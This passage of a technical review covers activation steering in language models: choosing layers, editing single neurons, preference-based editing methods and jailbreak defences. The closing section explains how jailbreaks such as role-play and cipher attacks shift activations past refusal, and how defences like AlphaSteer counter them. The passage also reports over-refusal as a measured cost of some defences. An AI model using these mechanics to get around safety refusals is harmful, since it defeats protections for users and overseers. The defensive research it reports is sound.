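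The title claims more than these results support. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so pairs on which the models differed more at that layer tended to gain less from the exchange. The four directions account for about 15% of the variance according to the text, but 98.6% according to a table. If the higher figure is right, we would expect them to do as well as the full activations. The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If the exchange covers the whole residual stream, making it after the last layer should cause the base model to answer almost exactly as the tuned one does, because only the final scoring step remains. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differ on these 80 pairs. The peak in the middle layers might then come from mixing two models rather than from anything the tuned model does by itself. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment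 covers one model family and part of one dataset.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights instead of activations between models. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a safety-trained model and a counterpart without that training. They divided the feedforward weights into blocks of four layers and copied blocks from the safety-trained model into its counterpart, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were selected first in all six searches (three sets of harmful prompts for each pair).

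That sounds like strong support for a middle-layer location, but the sizes of the effects are less impressive. In the DeepSeek-based pair, Zong and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts that the safe model refused and the other model answered:

| Weights copied from the safe model | Harmful prompts refused, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Feedforward, layers 8–11 | 13 |
| Feedforward, layers 20–23 | 11 |
| Feedforward, all 28 layers | 61 |
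| Attention, all 28 layers | 8 |
| Feedforward and attention, first half of the layers | 24 |
| Feedforward and attention, second half of the layers | 44 |

The best block beat the next best by two prompts, and the second half of the model restored more refusals than the first half, which contained the best block. In the Llama-based pair, by contrast, the first half did much better on two of the three prompt sets. The effects of the blocks also don't simply add up. In the DeepSeek-based pair, six of the seven feedforward blocks together restored 64 refusals. Adding the seventh reduced this to 61 and raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 23 to 33 in 100.

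Feedforward weights were important in Zong and colleagues' work, whereas in Steer2Edit the changes that strengthened refusal fell mostly on attention heads in later layers. The results may differ because Steer2Edit scores components by how much they write along a refusal vector, while Zong and colleagues copied whatever safety training had altered. Some weights may help a model recognise harm without writing much along that vector, so Steer2Edit would score them low.

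### One behaviour, many best layers

Using the same layer for every prompt is a compromise, because the best layer varies. Gadgil and colleagues compared a fixed layer with the layer that gave each prompt the highest steerability. The two were on average 3.8 layers apart in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 apart in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Across prompts, the best layers ranged from early to late in the model.

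They also constructed a small model to prove that such differences can arise even when the vectors are computed correctly. It has four possible input tokens and two numbers per activation. Layer 2 copies the activation from layer 1 but replaces negative numbers with zero. If the result is (a, b), the score for the desired behaviour simplifies to

score = 2a − 1 + g(b),

where g is 0 at b = 0, falls to −3 at b = 4, stays there until b = 12, and then rises by 0.75 for each further unit. The difference of means turns out to be (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

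The first token's activation at layer 1 is (1, −32). Adding (1, −6) there gives (2, −38), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0), so the score rises from 1 to 3. Adding (1, 4) at layer 2 instead gives (2, 4), which puts b at the bottom of the dip and lowers the score to 0. For the second token, which starts at (1, 16), the effects are reversed. The edit at layer 1 lowers b to 10, inside the dip, while the edit at layer 2 raises it to 20, well past the dip.

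| Input | Score, unedited | Score, edit at layer 1 | Score, edit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For every token, editing one layer helps and editing the other does harm. The proof depends on the score being non-linear, because if it were a linear function of the model's outputs, layer 2 would always be the better choice. Gadgil and colleagues argue that non-linear targets are realistic, since the behaviour people want isn't directly tied to predicting the next token. But the example was built to show the effect, so it proves that the best layer can vary, not that it often does.

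In the two real models, using the best layer for each prompt instead of one fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. These are upper limits, since finding the best layer requires testing every layer on the prompt and knowing which answer is desired. The best of 32 or 40 layers also can't score lower than the fixed layer on the same test.

A usable system has to predict the best layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues do this by embedding the prompt with a separate model and passing the result to a small neural network, which they train on the best layers found in earlier sweeps. With difference-of-means vectors, this predictor raised average steerability from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen. These gains of 19% and 12% are roughly a third and a seventh of the gains from always knowing the best layer. The share of prompts for which steering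 shifted behaviour in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The predictor also improved results in the larger Qwen3-32B, and when extra text in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

Its advantage held on most tests with longer answers, where it picked the best layer about 45% of the time for truthfulness and 40% for safety. These tests compare the probabilities of a good and a bad answer, so they are weaker evidence of what the model would write. For safety in Llama, average steerability rose from −0.045 at the fixed layer to 0.857, a large change, but the edit still moved only 56% of prompts in the right direction.

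Nelwan and Wicaksono asked a harder question: can choosing layers for each input beat the best fixed combination? They added vectors at three layers at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, using yes/no questions about six personality traits. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three, and they tested them all. They then compared the best fixed set, chosen with hindsight on the test questions themselves, with a simple per-input rule that takes the three layers with the largest individual effects on that question. The per-input rule won in 10 of 12 comparisons on Llama and 8 of 12 on Aya. (Each trait counts twice because they tried two ways of setting the strength.)

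This rule also needs the desired answer, so they trained a network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. The learned ranking beat the best fixed set of layers in 9 of 12 comparisons on Llama but only 5 of 12 on Aya. A simpler system predicts whether "yes" or "no" fits the trait, then uses a separate fixed set of layers for each answer. With the same rule for deciding how many layers to edit, it matched or beat the learned ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons, but finding the two sets took 155 times as many preparatory runs as the learned ranking. With an equal number of runs, the simpler system still won every comparison on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

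Much of the apparent benefit of choosing layers for each input may therefore come from knowing which answer to push towards. Some of the benefit is specific to the question, because a question's own best layers worked better than the best layers for another question with the same desired answer. But a system that can already predict the right "yes" or "no" has solved most of a yes/no test, and it can't use this shortcut in open-ended writing.

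The exact choice of layer may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. In the middle band, vectors from different layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. They were far from parallel, but unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that such layers can often substitute for one another. Editing several layers at once can make results worse. On one trait in Llama, editing the single layer with the best average effect raised the probability of the desired answer from 81.7% to 89.2%, while editing the top three at full strength lowered it to 73.6%.

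### Choosing a layer with fewer runs

A full sweep takes a lot of compute when each run involves generating text and judging it. Researchers can narrow the search with two statistics computed only from activations they have already recorded.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use the discriminability index d′, which measures how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the difference of means. They project every training activation onto that direction and compute

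d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺ + s⁻)),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the two groups and s⁺ and s⁻ are their variances. In the earlier formality example, the formal sentences have projections of 2.53 and 4.43, and the informal ones 0.63 and 0. The averages are 3.48 and 0.32 and the variances 0.9 and 0.1, so d′ = 3.16/√0.5 ≈ 4.5. A layer where the groups were equally far apart but more spread out would score lower.

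Hundia and colleagues tested d′ on five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Their full sweep covered 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. Editing only the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the improvement from the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

Hallucination was the weakest case in all three models:

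| Model | Unedited | Layer with highest d′ | Best of top three | Best in full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 72% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 48% | 66% | 66% |

In Llama, the top layer recovered barely a quarter of the available gain. Each figure is based on 50 test questions, so one question changes it by two percentage points, but the shortfalls in Llama and Gemma are much larger. These shortfalls are a good reason to test at least three layers when editing a model to reduce hallucination.

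d′ helps in choosing a layer even though Zou and colleagues found classification accuracy to be a poor guide to steering. They compared directions computed by different methods, whereas d′ is used here to compare layers with the method held fixed. The sweep started at layer 10 because previous work had found little effect in earlier layers, so it didn't test whether d′ would correctly rule those layers out.

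d′ remained useful when models wrote full answers, where the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the best gain, depending on which tokens supplied the training activations. Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether an edit would succeed on an individual prompt from where the prompt's activation fell along the direction. This worked for multiple-choice sets with high d′ but gave inconsistent results for full answers, so d′ is better suited to picking a layer for a behaviour than for each prompt.

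In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure how closely the contrasts agree with one another. They give the model the same question under two opposed instructions and take the difference between the activations at the last token of the prompt. Five pairs of instructions and 100 questions give 500 difference vectors at each layer. They then average the cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. A high average means that the instruction shifts the activations in much the same direction whatever the question. The formality example has only two differences, (2, 0) and (4, −2), so its average is the single cosine between them, 0.89.

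Layers with high agreement were more likely to respond well to steering. Robertson and colleagues then ran an automated search over layers and strengths, once with all layers and once with only the 15 best-aligned. Across three model families, the restricted search needed on average 39.8% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best result found. This reduction is smaller than the one reported for d′, but the two aren't directly comparable because the automated search was already more efficient than testing every combination.

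The best layers to edit differed between concepts, so a test that edits the same layer for every concept can make a good vector look weak. Im and Li's comparison of methods at layer 13 may have this problem.

### Strongest effects, wider spread and stored facts

The layer at which a vector has the strongest effect isn't necessarily the best place to train a change into the model. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how far the behaviour spread to others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They fitted

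Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve and α here is just the line's intercept. The slope β indicates how readily the behaviour spreads. With medical training and do-it-yourself questions, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. To see what this means, suppose that 16% of answers in both fields are unsafe at first, and that training raises the medical rate to 50%. The do-it-yourself rate would then reach about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one.

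The last layers gave the shallower slope in all ten combinations of fields, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such trend with depth, although the slopes were noisy where the edit had little effect. Sycophancy spread almost completely to new fields whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. A developer making an edit permanent therefore can't assume that the best layer from a sweep will also keep the change from spreading. However, the training experiments used example answers, and changes trained towards target activations, as in LoRRA, might spread differently.

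Knowing where a model stores something doesn't settle where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the tokens that name its subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers where this brought the answer back presumably carried the fact. The researchers then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feedforward layer, and compared its success at different layers with the results of the restoration test.

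Restoration results were almost unrelated to how well the rewriting worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewriting success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts that seemed to be stored there were slightly harder to rewrite there (a correlation of −0.13). The last layer probably accounts for much of the effect of layer choice, since average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. Hase and colleagues also devised an editing task that closely resembled the restoration test. Restoration results did correlate with success on that task, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. Their experiments changed weights to rewrite facts, so the result may not carry over exactly to steering vectors. Still, it is a good reason to test edits directly rather than rely on maps of where preferences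 or refusal reside, such as those of Chaudhury or Zong and colleagues.

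## Trials on preferences

Human preference data usually consists of prompts with two answers each, one of which a rater has marked as better. Developers normally use it to fine-tune a model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

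Preference data can also guide edits to a model's internal representations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), a variant of LoRRA training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, which adjusts activations during generation to raise a predicted reward. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) added preference pairs to RE-Control's training. AlignEZ, the method in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), needs no human labels because the model generates its own preference pairs.

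| Method | Layers edited | Preference data | Extra work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | Every second layer between 10 and 20, of 32 | Labelled pairs | Almost none (a small adapter) |
| RE-Control | Last layer | Reward scores for the model's own answers | 100 gradient steps per token |
| Pref-CTRL | Last layer | The same scores plus labelled pairs | 100 gradient steps per token |
| AlignEZ | Chosen by a selection procedure | Pairs the model writes itself | An edit at each selected layer |

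### Training towards preferred activations

LoRRA gives a chat model an instruction, such as to be truthful, and uses the resulting shift in its activations. This works only if the model already represents what the instruction asks for. Liu and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had much less preference training than the chat version, so they taught it the contrast first. They wrote one instruction describing a good, respectful and honest assistant and another describing a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. In the single-model version of RAHF, preferred answers go with the first instruction and rejected answers with the second, and training raises

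p(answer | matching instruction) / [p(answer | matching instruction) + p(answer | opposite instruction)].

This ratio is 0.5 if the instruction makes no difference, and 0.9 if the answer is nine times as likely under the matching instruction. The dual version instead fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on preferred answers and one on rejected ones.

Next, Liu and colleagues pass the same answer through the model with each instruction (or through the two copies) and subtract the activations token by token. Because the answer is identical, its topic and length largely cancel out. They then train a low-rank adapter on the starting model until its activations match the original ones plus five times this difference.

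The preference pairs came from the public UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Single-model RAHF won 87.4% of these comparisons and dual RAHF 87.0%, against 83.7% for DPO and 73.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. RLHF won only 44.7%, far less than even ordinary fine-tuning, so the RLHF run probably went badly and RAHF's lead over it is weak evidence for RAHF.

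The comparison with DPO is more informative. Six volunteers, who compared 100 dialogues each, preferred single-model RAHF in 41% of cases and DPO in 21%, and called the rest ties. The result was less clear on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Dual RAHF averaged 5.74, DPO 5.68 and single-model RAHF 5.51. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, dual RAHF had a larger lead over DPO, 6.06 to 5.18.

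The training data also differed. Liu and colleagues used one part of UltraFeedback to train DPO and to teach RAHF the contrast, then trained RAHF's adapter on a second part that was not used for DPO. RAHF also includes a round of full fine-tuning (two in the dual version) before the edit begins, so it saves little training compared with DPO. When Liu and colleagues left out that round and ran plain LoRRA, the MT-Bench score fell to 4.41, below the 4.77 for ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers. Much of RAHF's benefit thus depends on preference fine-tuning, and the results are better evidence for adding an edit to preference fine-tuning than for replacing fine-tuning with an edit.

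Liu and colleagues also varied the layers and the strength of the edits. For single-model RAHF, editing layers 2 to 12 gave a win rate of 62.4% and editing layers 20 to 30 gave 76.3%, both below the 87.4% for the middle layers. In the dual version, the late layers gave only 26.9%. The layer comparison used the same strength multiplier throughout, but differences between activations grow with depth, so the late edits were larger. Some of the middle layers' advantage may therefore come from a more suitable edit size.

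Raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 cut single-model RAHF's win rate from 87.4% to 67.5%, but its average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly, from 57.3% to 57.7%. An edit can evidently make a model's written answers much worse without lowering its scores on tests of this kind.

### Following a predicted reward

RE-Control keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small separate network, the value function V, to predict from the model's current state what reward the finished answer will get. V should match a reward model's score at the last token and, at every earlier token, its own prediction one token later. During training, information about the final score gradually passes back to the start of the answer.

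During generation, the method searches for an addition u to the activation that raises the prediction:

u ← u + α∇V(h + u).

The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which a small change to the activation raises V fastest, and α is the step size. After 100 steps, the model picks the next token from the edited activation, and the process repeats for the following token. The edit depends on what the model has written so far, unlike a fixed steering vector, which pushes every token the same way.

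The choice of the last layer makes RE-Control quite different from most steering. As *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) sets out, only the final scoring matrix W comes after the edit. With b as a list of constants, the token scores become

W(h + u) + b = (Wh + b) + Wu.

The edit therefore adds Wu to the original scores, which changes the probabilities of the next word but not how earlier layers process the prompt. It can work at a depth where fixed vectors usually do poorly, perhaps because the search optimises the addition separately for each token and needs no later computation to turn a concept into words.

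This flexibility requires more data, storage and computation. RE-Control used 349,000 prompts to gather states and rewards for one of its value functions. At run time, each gradient step passes forwards and backwards through a three-layer network with about 34 million weights. By a rough count, 100 steps require 6.7 billion multiplications, about as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process the token itself. This roughly doubles the arithmetic per token, and the steps have to run one after another.

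Pref-CTRL keeps this procedure and changes how V learns. RE-Control trains on individual scores, so nothing directly requires V to rank a preferred answer above a rejected one. Ashrafi and colleagues add the loss

L = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two values are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2. DPO uses the same form, but with changes in the model's log-probabilities in place of values. A second added term keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred one, because training only to widen the gap sometimes made results worse.

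Ashrafi and colleagues tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets. SHP contains Reddit questions with ranked comments, and HH-RLHF contains dialogues that raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three AI judges (Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5.1) compared each model's answer with the answer people preferred. The table gives the win rates from each judge in that order, in per cent.

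| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3-8B | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |

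Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, but half of the gains were 0.5 points or less. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even the gains of 0.2 points as statistically significant, though a gain that small is a net change of two prompts in 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. On two other datasets not used in training, Pref-CTRL gained about two points. These consistent gains suggest that the preference loss helps a little.

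The Pref-CTRL paper concludes that its method matches DPO, but DPO led in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 6.6 points. The DPO baseline was also light, training only rank-8 adapters. Still, Pref-CTRL comes close without changing any weights, which may matter to an operator who wants to switch the edit off for some requests.

The table has no row for the unedited models, so it can't show how much either edit improved them. Vicuna and Hermes are chat models that already write fluent, helpful answers, and they might beat many Reddit comments even without editing. Two other run-time baselines were tested on HH-RLHF with Hermes. Best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, did worse than Pref-CTRL with all three judges. Lee and colleagues' gated steering, which needs no gradient steps, did better than Pref-CTRL with two of the three.

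### Letting the model write the pairs

AlignEZ addresses the cost of collecting labels. It prompts a pretrained model to list traits of helpful and harmful answers, then to write answers with those traits. It looks for directions that separate the activations for helpful answers from those for harmful ones, and edits activations along these directions at run time, at layers chosen by a selection procedure.

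Adila (2026), in *Representation-Centric Approaches to Foundation Model Adaptation*, reports that the model's own pairs of helpful and harmful answers are noisy, but that a reward model consistently scored the helpful answers higher. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* reports improvements of up to 19.9% across several tasks and models. It also reports that AlignEZ improves DPO when only a small fraction of the labelled data is available, so the case for AlignEZ is strongest where labels are scarce.

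Adila also put the self-generated traits directly into the prompt. This lowered the net win rate (wins minus losses), while editing with the same traits raised it. Since both methods used the same information, that can't explain the difference. But pretrained models have had little or no training in following instructions, so prompting was at a disadvantage.

AlignEZ can also adjust several preferences at once, with a separate strength for each. Correlated preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, were harder to control independently.

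### Prompts, fine-tuning and better vectors

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ashrafi and colleagues compared their edits with a carefully written prompt. *AxBench* (2025) made that comparison on a simpler task, getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Its training examples paired a model's normal answer to an instruction with one that worked in elements of the concept, even if this made the answer less coherent. Prompting beat every editing method tested, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoder features, which had attracted much interest as steering vectors, did worse than simple baselines.

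Work since then has narrowed the gap, mainly by training the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed reference-free preference steering (RePS). The "preference" is between an answer that contains the concept and a neutral one, so no human raters are needed. RePS trains a vector by gradient descent so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the neutral one, and using it for suppression does the reverse. "Reference-free" means that the loss, unlike DPO's, doesn't need probabilities from a second, frozen copy of the model.

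On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed earlier steering methods that were trained only to imitate example answers. Wu and colleagues found that prompting still worked better, though RePS substantially narrowed the gap. When used to suppress a concept, RePS withstood jailbreak prompts that got models to ignore a written instruction.

The steering strength still matters after training. RePS selects it in a separate step, whereas *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) learns it together with the vector. Extending this joint learning to both adding and suppressing a concept would require a separate strength for each.

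John Hewitt of Columbia University makes a broader case for trained vectors in *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026). The form of an edit is the operation, such as adding a vector, and the estimator is the procedure used to find that vector. A poor result from a difference of means may therefore be due to the estimator rather than to vector addition. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites that note, RePS and BiPO as evidence that gradient-trained vectors steer better and preserve text quality. BiPO (2024) learns steering vectors from preference pairs, according to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026).

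This weakens the case for using the difference of means by default when a developer has the resources to train a vector. It doesn't contradict the earlier comparisons in which the difference of means did best, because those compared it with PCA and linear classifiers.

Changing a trained vector's strength or adding it to another vector can have unexpected effects. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. He designed the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary trained vectors may not behave this way. Still, the results mean an operator can't assume that doubling the strength gives more of the same behaviour, or that two edits will combine as expected.

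Sparse autoencoders may also have performed poorly partly because of how researchers picked the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the AxBench score of low-rank fine-tuning. However, supervision requires labelled examples, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was avoiding them.

### Single neurons as steering vectors

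In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reported that vectors already present in a model's weights can steer about as well as trained methods. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, using models with open weights. A feedforward network computes its update to the residual stream as

update = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … ,

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and wₙ is that neuron's output vector, which is the same for every input. Each neuron therefore already works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. To steer with one, a researcher adds wₙ to the stream whether or not the neuron is active.

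The method needs no training or labels, but someone still has to find the right neuron. To do this, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They looked at the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what the neuron contributes to the output. The readout can be essential. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the token "John" whether the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention the name.

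Many researchers had given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both findings help explain why a neuron's output vector can work as an edit.

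The *Neuron Persona Library*, an informal online demonstration, pushed each of the 442,368 feedforward neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 3.9% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were about half to one and a quarter times the typical length of the activation. An AI judge labelled the replies, and no human checked the labels. About a third of replies under strong pushes changed when the only difference was which prompts were processed together in a batch.

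Both projects steer models towards particular behaviours. It is not yet known whether one or a few neurons could capture the mixture of accuracy, tone, safety and detail that human raters reward.

### Judges, length and short conversations

The choice of judge can affect a win rate more than the choice of method. On SHP, Pref-CTRL with Vicuna had a win rate of 73.5% under the Llama judge and 53.7% under GPT-5.1, on the same prompts. On HH-RLHF with Hermes, Pref-CTRL was 5.6 points ahead of DPO under the DeepSeek judge but behind it under the other two. Ashrafi and colleagues also report average rewards, but they computed these with the same reward model they used to train the value function. A higher average therefore shows that the edit reached its training target, but not that people prefer the answers.

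Neither Ashrafi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues corrected their results for answer length. Ashrafi and colleagues told their judges to rate the "level of detail" along with helpfulness and harmlessness, which could reward longer answers directly. They also told the judges not to let the order of the answers affect the scores, but running each comparison in both orders is a more reliable check. Liu and colleagues' human comparisons provide some protection against length bias and broadly agreed with GPT-4, though people called ties more often. AlpacaEval 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark Liu and colleagues used, reports win rates that adjust for length.

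The models in the RAHF and Pref-CTRL trials had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests scored a single reply. Ashrafi and colleagues capped replies at 256 tokens and warn that longer texts or multi-turn conversations may need changes to the method. There is already some evidence of difficulty with longer answers. Liu and colleagues trained dual RAHF on only the first 64 tokens of each answer, because the instruction had less influence on later tokens and including them made the results worse.

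## Trials on jailbreak resistance

Jailbreaks are usually thought to work by moving a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so that the later layers don't trigger a refusal. Work from 2024 tied refusal in chat models largely to a single direction in activation space, and later work found more than one. Several defences therefore try to move the activations back, or to make the model refuse regardless of where the jailbreak moves them.

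### What a jailbreak does to the activations

In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier at each layer labelled prompts as harmless requests, undisguised harmful requests, or harmful requests disguised by an automated attack. From layer 10 or 11 onwards, accuracy stayed above 95%. Jailbreak prompts can therefore be distinguished from harmless ones by their activations, even when the model treats both alike. Classifiers trained on one type of attack also worked on two others, with over 90% accuracy in most layers of three of the models.

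*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 jailbreak prompts with minimally altered versions that were either plainly harmful or harmless. The activations of the jailbreaks stayed similar to those of the plainly harmful versions through the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. This is compatible with the classifier results, because a classifier can detect differences that similarity scores don't show. The late divergence suggests that the model still represents the harm in its middle layers and that much of the attack's effect occurs later.

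Different attacks may move activations to different regions. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven types of attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and found them in different regions, some of which overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots keep only three dimensions out of thousands, so prompts that overlap there may be well separated in the full space.

### Blocking attacks without refusing everything

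The simplest defence adds a refusal vector to the model's internal representations on every prompt. This vector is the mean representation of prompts the model refuses minus the mean representation of prompts it answers. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful questions and seven types of attack, including role-play, ciphers, automatically optimised text and rewrites by another model. It measured over-refusal with the XSTest benchmark's safe questions, which only look harmful. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

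| Edit | Attack success rate | Safe questions not answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 8% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 96% | 65% |
| Refusal vector with the part linked to false refusals removed | 17% | 38% | 80% |
| Gated refusal vector | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 9% | 84% |

Adding the vector everywhere blocked every attack, but the model also stopped answering almost all the safe questions. Removing the part of the vector linked to false refusals let the model answer more of the safe questions, though it still failed to answer more than a third of them.

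Lee and colleagues' version of gating, described earlier, kept over-refusal low on XSTest. But with it, all three models scored zero on both sets of maths problems, apparently because the gate misclassified maths as harmful requests. Lee and colleagues' own gates rarely blocked ordinary instructions, so a gate can evidently be accurate on the kinds of prompt used to calibrate it and fail badly on others. Better calibration might have avoided the failure on maths.

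AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no gate with a matrix Δ that computes a different edit for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh, with ΔH_b = 0.

Here λ is the steering strength, and each column of H_b is the activation at the last token of a harmless prompt. The null-space constraint, ΔH_b = 0, means that the edit must be zero on all these activations. To satisfy it, Sheng and colleagues write Δ = MP, where P keeps only the part of an activation that is orthogonal to the harmless activations. They then fit M so that MPh is close to the refusal vector r for harmful prompts, with a penalty that keeps the matrix small.

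For example, suppose all harmless activations lie along the first axis, such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful prompt has the activation (3, 2). P removes the first number, leaving (0, 0) for the harmless prompts and (0, 2) for the harmful one. If r = (−1, 1), the matrix M can turn (0, 2) into (−1, 1), so with λ = 1 the harmful prompt receives the full refusal vector and the harmless prompts receive nothing. A jailbreak with activation (4, 1) would receive half the vector, and one entirely along the first axis would receive none. The method therefore relies on jailbreaks remaining distinguishable from harmless prompts, as the SafeInt classifiers suggest they do.

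Activations on harmless prompts vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact constraint would allow little or no editing. Sheng and colleagues therefore ignore the directions in which these activations vary least, which makes the edit on harmless prompts small rather than zero. AlphaSteer reduced attack success from 79% to 3% in Qwen 2.5 and from 75% to 2% in Gemma 2, while the share of safe questions left unanswered rose by less than three percentage points in each model. Win rates against the unedited models were 48% to 49%. AlphaSteer was least effective against cipher attacks on Llama, 37% of which still succeeded. Sheng and colleagues note that its effectiveness on large reasoning models is unknown.

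### Retraining early or late layers

Layer-specific editing (LED), introduced by Zhao and colleagues, changes weights instead of adding a vector at run time. They first identified the layers on which the model's refusals depend most. In four models, these "safety layers" were mainly early ones. They then used the model's final scoring matrix to convert each layer's activation into probabilities for the next token, and computed

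T = p(opening token of the harmful answer) / p(most likely token).

If a layer assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", and the harmful answer begins with "Sure", then T = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Zhao and colleagues chose layers with an average T above 0.5 as targets, which were layers 29 to 31 in both models tested. They left these layers unchanged and retrained safety layers and a few middle layers until the activations reaching the targets led to safe answers.

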